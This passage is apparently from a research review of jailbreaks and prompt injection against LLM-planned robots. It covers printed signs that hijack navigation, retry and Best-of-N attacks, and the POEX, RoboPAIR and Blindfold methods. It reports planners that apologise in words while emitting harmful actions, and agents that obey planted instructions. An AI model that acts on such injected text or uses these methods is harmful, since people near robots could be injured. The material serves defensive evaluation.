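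Suppose the speech recogniser gets each word wrong 5% of the time, independently. An attack that needs 20 exact words arrives intact 0.95^20 of the time, or about 36%. A fluent request that depends on three words, perhaps a verb, an object and a person, keeps all three 0.95^3 of the time, or about 86%. It may still work with some of those three words wrong if the planner can infer the intended meaning. If the request is wrapped in a story, the extra length hardly matters, because most of the added words only provide context.

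Transcription errors can also work against the defender. A recogniser could drop the word that would have triggered a refusal, or drop the "not" from a harmless warning and leave a dangerous command. If it gets only the target wrong, the robot may carry out the attack on something the attacker didn't choose. Repeating a spoken sentence also gives an attacker new attempts, because the transcript can differ each time, whereas retyping a sentence produces the same text.

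Some models now process audio directly rather than a transcript. The argument about exact spelling doesn't apply to them in the same form, because they receive accent, echo and background sound along with the words. These could make a model miss a request, or make the request less similar to the ones it learned to refuse.

### Signs along a robot's route

A written sign lets someone give a robot instructions without speaking to it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means that a model treats text from a third party as an instruction. Most of the signs in these studies are adversarial instructions rather than text-level jailbreaks, because a model would not normally refuse to move forward or choose another basket.

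Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured how well such a sign works from different camera positions. They put printed commands in front of a small camera-equipped vehicle navigated by one of six models, all from 2024 or earlier. The averages below are across the six models.

| Condition | Average success | Range across models |
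|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 81–99% |
| 3 m | 77% | 50–89% |
| 5 m | 23% | 5–36% |
| Facing the camera | 92% | 67–99% |
| Turned 45° | 71% | 53–82% |
| Turned 60° | 15% | 3–31% |
| Daytime | 91% | 61–100% |
| Night | 86% | 55–97% |
| Smooth floor, clear image | 92% | 67–99% |
| Rough grass, blurred image | 41% | 25–55% |

Distance, angle and blur had large effects, unlike lighting, which mattered little. Ling and colleagues call the attack "highly robust" to changes in viewpoint, which is true up to about 20° but clearly not at 60°. Their simulations also overestimated success at steep angles. With the same six models, average success at 60° was 41% in one simulator and 54% in the other, compared with 15% in the physical trials. Volunteers rated the text at that angle 3 out of 5 for legibility, so people could still partly read signs that the models mostly failed to follow.

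An attack counted as successful whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the model's output. A reply that quoted the sign and then rejected it could therefore count, so the rate of changed behaviour may be lower than the success rate.

However, a vehicle moving towards the sign gives the model several chances to read it. The letters appear larger as the vehicle approaches, and the rate rises from 23% at 5 m to 93% at 1 m. This helps the attacker when one obeyed command, such as an order to stop, is enough. It would help much less if the attack had to work continuously from far away.

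A model that reads text in images more accurately can also be easier to attack. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put a second vehicle in front of a small robotic car, so the right decision was to stop, and added printed signs telling the car to go ahead. They scored the commands the model gave for photographs taken in different positions and lighting. GPT-4o gave the dangerous command 4% of the time with no sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. In the simulated tests, too, the signs carried over to new images better on GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then told it to move forward because of the sign.

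The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, but both affected success. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time. Tuning the colours as well raised this to 73%, while tuned colours with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time. A sign tuned to one camera image succeeded on 84% of the images used to make such signs and 48% of new ones. A sign tuned to many images, an approach similar to EOT, succeeded on 73% and 71% respectively.

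Simulated rain lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 91% to 80% in a task where a drone searched for a police car, and left it about the same in the landing task. Against InternVL, the success rate rose by about 10 percentage points in both tasks, but the stated margins of error are also about 10 points, so the increase may be noise. InternVL also gave the attacker's preferred answer for 15% to 22% of dry images with no sign in them, and rain may have made that error more common rather than strengthening the attack.

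Results from smart glasses also suggest that physical conditions weaken signs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested 12 models on photographs from more than 200 places and report success rates of up to 96% in simulation and up to 60% in real settings. These are maximums rather than averages, so their ratio gives only a rough estimate of how much physical conditions reduce success.

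### Reading a sign and obeying it

A model can read a sign correctly and still ignore it. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating whether a model follows a note it has read, because they kept the camera and the note in fixed positions. They photographed a robot arm's workspace with a printed note in view and asked three models to plan a fruit-sorting task. The arm never moved. The notes redirected the plan in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never redirected the plan.

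Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes presented as coming from the system, an operator or a safety rule worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had worded the task. Both models were more vulnerable when the user stated the sorting rule in full, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace. Rearranging the baskets and the fruit had little effect.

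Samarakoon and colleagues' counts suggest that Qwen noticed the note less often than GPT-4o and Gemini did, and also rejected it more often when it did notice it. They attribute its resistance to inattention and state that it complied whenever its explanation mentioned the note. Qwen's explanation mentioned the note in about a quarter of trials, compared with a third for GPT-4o and half for Gemini. In those trials, Qwen complied only 21% of the time, compared with about 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini. These figures only roughly separate reading from obeying, because an explanation is an imperfect record of what a model took in.

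Newer models will probably read small or tilted signs better than the models in these trials. Fewer attacks will then fail because of misreading, which is unrelated to safety, and an attack's success will depend more on whether the model treats a sign as an order.

Labels can still mislead a robot when they supply information it needs for its task. In Burbano and colleagues' search task, the right words on a civilian car made GPT-4o identify it as the police car in about nine out of ten images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of written-word attacks on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which such attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Samarakoon and colleagues' labels may have failed because the user had already said where the fruit should go.

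When Samarakoon and colleagues covered all text in the image before the model received it, no attack succeeded. Telling the model to ignore written instructions was less reliable and left GPT-4o with a 6.7% attack rate. But covering all text also prevents a robot from reading medicine labels and warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two demonstrations with a robot arm that used GPT-4o as its planner. In one, the planner ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and directed the arm to move the painted toy. In the other, a few unrelated words in a nearby artwork made the planner raise a safety alert and refuse a harmless request.

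## How randomness changes the chance of refusal

A model may refuse a jailbreak on one try and comply on the next, even when the wording arrives intact. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At 0, it always picks the most probable one. The first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses or produces a plan, so a little randomness there can change the outcome.

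Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Larsen put 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording, to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different tries. At a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed changed the verdict on 13% to 24% of requests. Even at 0, the verdict changed on 5% to 12%, probably because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run and the grading model wasn't perfectly consistent. Turning sampling off therefore makes a planner's refusals more repeatable, but some will still vary.

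The rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, the most random setting, though Larsen thinks this may only reflect less coherent answers. In the one model that Larsen examined by topic, requests for copyrighted text made up about an eighth of the set but most of the unstable cases. Requests with words such as "bomb" or "kill" got more consistent verdicts, so responses to a blunt order to hurt someone would probably vary less than the overall figures suggest.

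### Ten queries in one task

A planner that writes its whole program in advance answers once per task, while one that works in a loop answers again after every action, perhaps ten times in all. How the extra answers affect the attack's chance of success depends on what the attacker needs.

Suppose all ten answers must comply, because a single refusal ends the task. If each complies with probability 0.9, the chance of ten in a row is

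0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

Now suppose one compliant answer is enough, because a single movement does the harm and a refusal only makes the robot wait and ask again. If each answer complies with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

An attacker who needs all ten answers usually fails even if the model complies 90% of the time, but an attacker who needs only one answer out of ten usually succeeds even if the model refuses 90% of the time.

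How the controller treats a refusal can matter as much as how often the model refuses. Suppose all ten steps must go through, but the controller handles a refusal like any other error and asks up to two more times. If each answer has a 90% chance of compliance, a step fails only when the model refuses three times in a row, which happens 0.1% of the time. All ten steps then go through about 99% of the time, compared with 35% without retries. An engineer might well add such retries just to make the robot more reliable.

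In practice, the ten steps won't all have the same chance of refusal. Picking up a knife is an ordinary kitchen action, and perhaps only a later step looks harmful. The exponent should then be the number of steps where the model has some reason to refuse, which may be one or two.

All of these figures also assume that every answer is an independent draw with the same chance of compliance. Repeating the same prompt breaks that assumption, because a model tends to treat a given request the same way each time. If a model always accepts 90% of requests and never accepts the rest, it gives ten compliant answers in a row for 90% of requests, not the 35% expected under independence. Likewise, if it always accepts 10% of requests and never accepts the rest, ten tries produce at least one compliant answer for 10% of requests, not 65%. Larsen's results lie between these extremes and full independence,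 since most requests got the same verdict on all 20 tries. An attacker who needs every answer to comply therefore succeeds more often than independence would predict, while one who needs only a single compliant answer succeeds less often.

The planner's history may add to the effect. If the controller keeps earlier steps in the prompt, then by step ten the prompt contains nine steps the model has already agreed to, which may make a refusal less likely.

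Blindfold's stability test is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Huang and colleagues ran their attack 100 times on each of 20 harmful instructions, and more than 90% of runs got past the safeguards in each of four categories of harm. They repeated the test at several temperatures, but these were the temperatures of the attacker's own models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, which compose the instructions. They don't state the target's temperature. Pass rates were about 91% to 95% with Llama and 96% to 98% with Gemma. The details need some caution, because the paper lists temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 but reports a peak "around 0.5". The attack evidently works despite randomness in how the attacker's model words it. It is less clear whether it works despite randomness in the robot's planner, because the test did not vary that separately.

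An average of 90% also fits different patterns. If each of the five instructions in a category passes 90% of the time, independently on each run, an instruction picked at random has a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row. If four always pass and the fifth passes half the time, the average is still 90%, but that chance rises to about 80%. Results for each instruction would show which pattern is closer.

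### Retrying with small changes

An attacker who needs only one compliant answer can succeed more often by varying the prompt than by repeating it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) retried each harmful request with new random changes until they got a harmful answer or had made N attempts. The changes kept the request intelligible but altered the characters of typed text, the look of text shown in an image, or the sound of a recorded voice, including its speed, pitch and background noise. The researchers tested 159 requests and checked by hand every answer that their software flagged as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

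| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Image, 7,200 tries | Audio, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Asked once without changes, Claude complied with 0.6% of the typed requests and Gemini with none. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The way success grew with the number of tries may be more lasting. Hughes and colleagues found that, for text, images and audio alike, it roughly followed a power law:

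−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Here a sets how hard the model is to break at the start, and b sets how quickly further tries help. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reanalyzes the same data and reports a = 3.436 and b = 0.312 for typed requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those values imply a success rate of about 19% after 10 tries, 44% after 100 and 82% after 10,000. If tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every request, a 19% success rate after 10 tries would have risen to about 87% after 100, but the observed rate was 41%. Some requests were much harder than others, and the same requests were often hard for different models.

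Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that separates changing the prompt from repeating it. Suppose an attacker makes N variations of a request and gets M answers to each. Let p be the chance that one answer to one variation is harmful. Then

success(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [ average over variations of (1 − p)^M ]^N }

If half the variations of a request work 20% of the time and the other half never work, the average success rate is 10%. Trying one variation ten times succeeds about 45% of the time, because it may be one that never works, while trying ten variations once each succeeds about 65% of the time. The advantage was larger in trials by Hughes and colleagues, where changing the prompt succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeating it unchanged, with 500 tries on typed requests.

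Biroli disputes the fixed power law because failures became rare faster than such a law predicts. This fits the results of Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli tested only small open models and mostly added noise to their internal representation of the words, not to the words themselves. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the grader. When people checked answers from one model, they agreed with only 14% of the main grader's verdicts of harm, although the curve kept its shape with a stricter grader.

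The disagreement matters little for robots, because few attackers could make thousands of attempts on one. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker can make only a small number of attempts, since people nearby can see what the robot does. Physical retries also take time and may disturb the scene.

A prompt that has worked once isn't a reliable attack. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts at a temperature of 1, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. That may be enough for an attacker who needs one bad action, but one who needs ten compliant answers in a row would almost never get them. At a temperature of 0, such prompts mostly either kept working or kept failing, so this setting can make successful jailbreaks repeatable as well as refusals.

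### Noise from the room and the sensors

Ordinary changes in a scene might supply the variation without any effort from the attacker. The camera image differs a little each time the robot looks, and an object detector may pass a slightly different list to the planner. If the robot asks again after a refusal, it then sends a new prompt, even with sampling turned off. Best-of-N still worked at a temperature of 0, though its success rate on typed requests was 0.7 percentage points lower on one model and up to 27.7 points lower on another.

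Natural variation would probably help an attacker less than deliberate changes do. Hughes and colleagues found that models mostly resisted any single kind of change to images or sound, and that attacks succeeded by trying many random combinations. Two camera frames taken a second apart are also nearly the same, and the difference between them doesn't change a typed instruction. The experiment did not include natural variation, so how much it helps is unknown.

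*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether a noisy image weakens a model's safety training more than its abilities. The study added slight random noise to the images given to three open models. It measured ability with questions about images, scored out of 100, and safety with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies.

| Model | Ability score, clean → noisy | Toxic replies, clean → noisy |
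|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 → 54.4 | 50.5% → 57.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 33.0 → 31.3 | 57.7% → 60.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 → 24.0 | 34.8% → 44.1% |

Noise made the models' replies more toxic and reduced their ability. MiniGPT-4's toxic replies rose by about a quarter while its ability fell by a tenth. InternVL2's toxicity also rose more than its ability fell, but the difference was smaller. LLaVA changed little on either measure, and its rise in toxicity may be chance. Heavier noise also raised the rate of toxic replies in four later models, by 3.1 percentage points for Llama 3.2 Vision and 9.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. But a toxic reply is not the same as a failure to refuse a dangerous command, and the two scales aren't directly comparable. Noise may weaken refusal in robots too, but probably not by the same amounts.

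Wang and colleagues also tried images that an attacker had optimised to break MiniGPT-4's safety training. These raised the rate of toxic replies to between 54% and 67%. Cleaning the images by adding a little noise and then reconstructing them lowered the rate to about 45%, almost exactly the rate for an ordinary image with random noise. Both rates were well above the 34.8% for a clean image, so noise weakened the optimised attack but strengthened the effect of a plain prompt. Further training on safety examples and noisy images largely removed the effect of noise on MiniGPT-4, whose rate was then 16.0% with clean images and 16.5% with noisy ones. InternVL2 also improved but still did worse with noise.

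Models' abilities seem fairly robust compared with their refusals. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models perform well despite many common image defects, presumably because these are frequent in their training data, though blur, snow and random noise cause more trouble. This is worrying for a robot, which could still find a knife in an image that had slightly weakened its refusals.

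Noise can also hide the hazard that would give a model reason to refuse. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), a study of driving scenes, found that models often left pedestrians and traffic signs out of their descriptions, and that darkness and motion blur made one model mention more objects that weren't there. A planner that misses a person beside a table has less reason to refuse to swing the robot's arm across it. However, severe degradation sometimes reduced confident but wrong safety judgements, because the models gave vaguer answers. A vague answer might stop a planner from producing a usable plan, which would weaken an attack but also stop harmless tasks.

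Whether a request includes an image may matter more than the image's quality. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-V refused about 80% of unsafe requests given as text alone but just under 50% when the request included an image. Further checks suggested that the models recognised the harmful intent but their safety training failed. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern in trials by Balakrishnan and colleagues, complying far less often when the whole request was in the picture. Refusal rates from text-only tests are therefore a doubtful guide to the behaviour of a robot whose camera is always on.

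### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A robot's spoken reply doesn't always show whether it refused. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied LLM planners that return a reply for the user and a list of actions for the controller in the same structured answer. In one exchange, the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to attack a person with a knife. The reply was an apology, but the list included commands to move the knife to the person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training focuses on ordinary language and covers code-like output less well.

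Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only talk to the robot, and wrote 277 harmful requests in seven categories, from physical harm to fraud. They tested five models with the plain requests and with three kinds of attack, which change the role the model plays, exploit the gap between its words and actions, or reword the request so that its parts seem innocent. Plain requests produced harmful actions 24% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. The attack on the gap between words and actions raised this to between 36% and 75%, and for GPT-4o from 24% to 54%. These rates count harmful actions whatever the model replied, so they don't show how often a harmful action came with an apology. They set the temperature to 0, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the mismatch between words and actions.

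A model can also agree to a harmful request without acting on it. When Zhang and colleagues tried 100 existing chatbot jailbreaks, the rate of harmful actions fell from 25% with plain requests to roughly 15% or less with every type of jailbreak. The model often accepted the harmful request but dropped its role as a robot, so it produced harmful text and no actions. An evaluator who read only the replies would have counted these cases as successful attacks.

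An apology that comes with a harmful action therefore counts as compliance in the ten-query calculation. A controller could discard actions that conflict with the reply. Zhang and colleagues tested an automatic check for such conflicts on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. The check cut the success rate of the attack that exploits the gap between words and actions from 36% to 21%. It cut the role-changing attack's success rate only from 40% to 34%, because the words and actions usually agree in that attack.

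## From an accepted request to a plan the robot can run

A planner that accepts a harmful request still has to write a plan that its robot can run. Suppose the request is to break a vase, and the robot's skills are grasping an object, moving the gripper to a position and opening the gripper. The planner may call a "smash" skill that nobody programmed. It may put the steps in the wrong order and open the gripper before the arm has lifted the vase. It may choose the wrong position and release the vase just above the table, so it lands without breaking. Or the plan may include a movement the arm cannot make, such as reaching beyond its full length.

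If a plan calls for a skill the robot doesn't have, a checker like the one in Lu and colleagues' system usually rejects the plan before anything moves. The arm's own limits can stop an impossible reach. But steps in the wrong order or with the wrong positions are still valid commands, so the robot carries them out.

### What planners did with plain requests

To measure these losses, Lu and colleagues built a set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks for a simulated arm. A language model proposed the tasks from a description of the arm's limits and skills, and human experts revised them. The harmful tasks include stabbing a person, breaking a vase and pouring water into a socket. The table shows the LLM judges' five-point scale for the harmful tasks.

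| Score | What the planner produced | Accepted | Executable harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refusal | No | No |
| 2 | A harmless plan in place of the harmful one | Yes | No |
| 3 | A harmful plan with an error that stops it from working | Yes | No |
| 4 | A working harmful plan with unnecessary steps | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | A working harmful plan with no unnecessary steps | Yes | Yes |

In the first experiment, 20 models from early 2025 or before received the harmful requests without any attack. On average, the models accepted 88% of the requests and wrote an executable harmful plan for 76%, a transfer ratio of 0.87. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused most requests, accepting 5%. The next lowest acceptance rate was 55%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

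The planner's setup prompt seems to explain much of this. The standard prompt describes the model as a generator of robot code and includes examples. With a bare prompt that only told the model to turn instructions into actions, average acceptance fell to 43%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 100% to 3%. Adding safety rules to the standard prompt lowered the average to 39%, but some models then did worse on harmless requests. GPT-4o refused every harmful request but produced working plans for only 14% of the harmless ones, down from 97%.

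The harmless tasks also provide a check on whether accepted harmful requests fail for ordinary reasons. The table shows seven of the 20 models with the standard prompt.

| Model | Working plans, harmless tasks | Harmful requests accepted | Executable harmful plans | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 50% | 94% | 48% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69% | 94% | 67% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97% | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
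| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 73% | 57% | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 95% | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 97% | 93% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 90% | 87% | 0.97 |

Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3-8B failed on harmless tasks about as often as on the harmful ones they accepted, so their failures look like ordinary incompetence. Gemma, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 planned nearly every harmless task correctly but failed on 18% to 30% of the harmful requests they accepted. The harmful tasks may have been harder, although GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o had little trouble with them. Some of these failures may instead have been indirect refusals, in which the model accepted the request but wrote a harmless plan that scored 2. Lu and colleagues also suspect that leftover caution makes a model write more faulty plans.

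### Attacks that win agreement and attacks that produce plans

Lu and colleagues next compared two attacks on three small open models, this time with the safety rules in the prompt. GCG, a standard chatbot attack, is meant to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Their own attack, POEX, is meant to produce a harmful plan that the robot can execute. The table gives both rates as shares of all 150 harmful requests.

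| Model | Wording | Accepted | Executable harmful plan | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain request | 7.33% | 2.67% | 0.36 |
| | GCG | 56.00% | 16.67% | 0.30 |
| | POEX | 36.00% | 24.00% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | Plain request | 32.00% | 31.33% | 0.98 |
| | GCG | 100.00% | 54.67% | 0.55 |
| | POEX | 100.00% | 82.67% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain request | 50.67% | 44.00% | 0.87 |
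| | GCG | 74.00% | 54.67% | 0.74 |
| | POEX | 78.00% | 74.67% | 0.96 |

Llama accepted more requests under the chatbot attack than under POEX, but the chatbot attack produced fewer executable plans. Ranking the two by acceptance would therefore put the attack that is less likely to do harm first.

The results on Ministral show that a model can accept a request without producing a plan the robot can run. GCG raised the number of accepted requests from 48 to 150, but the number of executable plans rose only from 47 to 82. The added string may have disrupted the planning, or the model may have planned badly for, or evaded, the requests it would otherwise have refused.

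Some chatbot jailbreaks worked less well than plain requests. Lu and colleagues tested an attack from the BadRobot study that changes the role the model plays. It lowered acceptance from 32% to 13% on Ministral and from 51% to 15% on Qwen. They think such prompts conflict with the instructions telling the model it is controlling a robot, which would fit BadRobot's own trials of chatbot jailbreaks.

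POEX's advantage over GCG is probably somewhat inflated. Its search stopped when the LLM judges scored a plan 4 or 5, and scores on the same scale decided the final results, so the search may have found wording that suited the judges as well as the robot. In tests on Ministral, every version of the attack had a 100% acceptance rate. Changing only what the search optimised raised the share of executable plans from 54.67% to 56.67%, while changing only the test for success raised it to 63.33%. Making both changes raised it to 82.67%.

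The paper also reports separate "attack success" figures for GCG and two other chatbot attacks, but these figures don't give usable transfer ratios because a different judge scored each stage. For example, one attack on GPT-3.5-turbo apparently succeeded on 0.67% of requests yet produced executable harmful plans for 17.14%.

### Asking for actions the robot has

An attack can also fail because it asks for the wrong thing. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) starts with PAIR, a chatbot attack in which one language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer so that the first model can try again. PAIR works well on chatbots, but on robots its prompts often ask for information, such as a tutorial, when the attacker needs an action. When it does get code, the code may ignore obstacles in the room or call functions the robot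 doesn't have, such as one for detonating a bomb.

RoboPAIR, a version of the PAIR attack for robots, gives the attacking model a description of the robot's functions and has the judge model consider whether the answer contains code. It also adds a syntax checker, another language model that scores whether every function in the answer exists on the robot. The search stops early only if an answer passes both the judge and the checker. Otherwise it makes ten attempts and keeps the best one.

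Robey and colleagues tested both methods on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner. The planner received a partial map and could use only a fixed set of high-level commands. They ran five trials of each of seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person.

| Wording | Successful trials out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 |
| PAIR | 5 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 30 |
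| Plain request, then the same actions with fewer details | 32 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 |

All five of PAIR's successes came from one task, covert surveillance, and it failed every trial of the other six tasks. Robey and colleagues attribute its low score to errors in using the planner's commands. The planner was evidently capable of the tasks, because repeating a refused request with fewer details worked 32 times. PAIR lacked information about the robot, and a list of the robot's functions was enough to supply it.

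The 35 successes are an imperfect measure of physical harm. A trial counted as a success if the robot took actions that served the harmful goal, and for some tasks those actions were mild. In the published example of the bomb task, the robot inspected a person nearby and then named a place to put the bomb. The plan it returned contained only that answer.

### Checking each step in advance

The Blindfold attack is designed to present a harmful goal as a series of ordinary-looking actions. Huang and colleagues ran it on 187 instructions in VirtualHome, a simulated home, against eight models from 2024 and early 2025. The planners had a safety prompt, and the attacker got one attempt at each instruction. On every model, more than 80% of attacks got past the safeguards, but many of those still failed to do what the attacker intended.

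One part of Blindfold is meant to prevent such failures. Before the attacker sends anything, a program checks the planned steps by tracking where everything is and what the robot is holding. If a one-armed robot already holds a cup, for example, the program reports that the robot can't pick up a phone, and the attacker's language model revises the steps. Another part disguises the harmful step among harmless ones. Huang and colleagues removed each part in turn. Each cell in the table is the share of attacks that got past the safeguards multiplied by the share of those that the robot completed, which gives the success rate for all attacks.

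| Version | GPT-4o | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27.4% × 26.4% = 7.2% | 29.7% × 12.2% = 3.6% |
| Blindfold without the feasibility check | 88.4% × 41.9% = 37.0% | 95.9% × 19.3% = 18.5% |
| Blindfold without the disguise | 59.8% × 80.1% = 47.9% | 61.0% × 49.2% = 30.0% |
| Full Blindfold | 93.2% × 77.6% = 72.3% | 98.1% × 46.9% = 46.0% |

Removing the feasibility check weakened the attack more than removing the disguise did. A test that measured only how often requests got past the safeguards would have suggested the opposite, because on GPT-4o removing the check lowered that rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 33 for removing the disguise. The disguise's extra steps also lowered completion by about 2.5 points on each model, since some of them could be executed but interfered with the goal.

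More capable models completed more of the requests they accepted. Phi-4 accepted slightly more attacks than GPT-4o but completed far fewer of them. Huang and colleagues report the same pattern more generally, with commercial models ahead of open ones and larger open models ahead of smaller ones. The exact size of the differences is uncertain because both full-attack figures in the table fall outside the 60.3% to 74.5% range the paper gives for completion across all the models.

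Completion also depended on the kind of robot. More than 90% of attacks got past the safeguards in each of four simulators, but completion was notably lower in ManiSkill, where the planner has to control the arm in more detail.

### Incompetence or noise

Planner mistakes cause most of these losses, and execution noise causes few of them. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of attacks, random sampling was off and the judges scored only the written plans, so neither randomness nor a slipping gripper caused the failures.

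Blindfold's feasibility check gives another reason to think so. It runs before the robot moves, so it can catch a planning error but cannot predict a random slip. Adding it removed about 61% of the failures on GPT-4o and 34% on Phi-4. Phi-4, the weaker model, may have gained less because the check corrected the attacker's list of steps, but the robot's planner still had to turn that list into commands.

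In the most useful comparison, Lu and colleagues took the attack wording they had found on Llama-3-8B and tried it unchanged on three commercial models as planners, again with the safety rules in place.

| Planner | Accepted | Executable harmful plan | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.00% | 24.00% | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.33% | 31.33% | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.00% | 27.33% | 0.91 |
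| GPT-4-turbo | 30.46% | 29.14% | 0.96 |

All four planners accepted about a third of the requests. Llama failed to produce a plan the robot could run for a third of the requests it accepted, while the other three failed on between 4% and 11% of theirs. The planners may have accepted different requests, but the wording was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the planner or from which requests it accepted.

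Disguised refusals, unstable output and the attacker's ignorance of the robot also account for some of the loss. Disguised refusals are a form of safety and may persist as planners improve. Unstable output is closer to noise, and Huang and colleagues blame it for some failures of the attacks they compared with Blindfold. Exact coordinates in a command have to match the robot's viewpoint, which the attacker usually can't see. A more capable planner could partly make up for this by working out the coordinates from a description of the goal.

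If the loss comes mainly from planners' incompetence, it should shrink as planners improve, even if the attacks don't. Specialised attacks should also lose some of their advantage, because a planner that writes working code for almost anything needs less help from the attacker.

### Planners from 2026

Planners have improved quickly on harmless tasks. In their survey of robot programs, Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system in which coding agents write robot programs and repair them after failed runs. With the same simulator, robot commands and starting positions, it succeeded on a simulated nut-assembly task 9% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, 98% with Opus 5 and 100% with Opus 5.5. Another system, OpenRUA, gives a coding agent little more than a terminal and access to the robot's sensors and motors. With Opus 5 it completed 99% of CaP-Bench, a set of robot programming tasks. In the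 benchmark's original trials, human-written programs averaged 88.5%, and no model writing its program in one pass matched them.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested whether such agents also complete harmful tasks. They connected OpenAI's GPT-6 models to a simulated arm through Codex, a coding agent, and gave the models 36 tasks with a dangerous outcome. In 17, the request was innocent but the scene made it dangerous, as when a user asks the robot to wipe a power strip and the cloth is wet. In eight, the user openly asked for something harmful or prohibited. In the other 11, someone else had planted instructions in an email or other text the agent read.

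None of the models refused any task, so the success rate is also the transfer ratio. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 0.72 to 0.94 when Sun and Zhang raised the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. GPT-6 Sol reached 0.91 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.80. Li and colleagues cite an older test in which a GPT-4 planner rejected 7% of hazardous household tasks and reached the hazardous outcome in 51%, a ratio of about 0.55. The two sets of tasks differ, so only the rise within GPT-6 Astra is a fair comparison.

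That rise is consistent with better planning removing failures, since thinking longer doesn't change the arm or the scene. On open requests for harm, Astra went from 4 successes in 8 tasks to 7 in 7, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Some successes also required no movement, because a planted instruction to change the robot's settings counted as a success as soon as the agent saved the change.

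The high acceptance that Lu and colleagues found has also persisted. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on five dangerous tasks, with little or no adversarial wording. The models refused 73% of requests for text instructions, but only 25% when they had to write robot code in simulation and 19% when they controlled the gripper's position directly. Only one task, stabbing a doll, was openly violent. The others included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, so a model may also have complied because it missed the danger.

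Failure to recognize objects doesn't always explain why the models missed the danger. When Sun and colleagues told the models what the objects were, the refusal rate during gripper control stayed about the same, at 18%. When the models had the same list of objects but were asked only to describe their plan in text, they refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. They refused it in none of the trials where they controlled the gripper.

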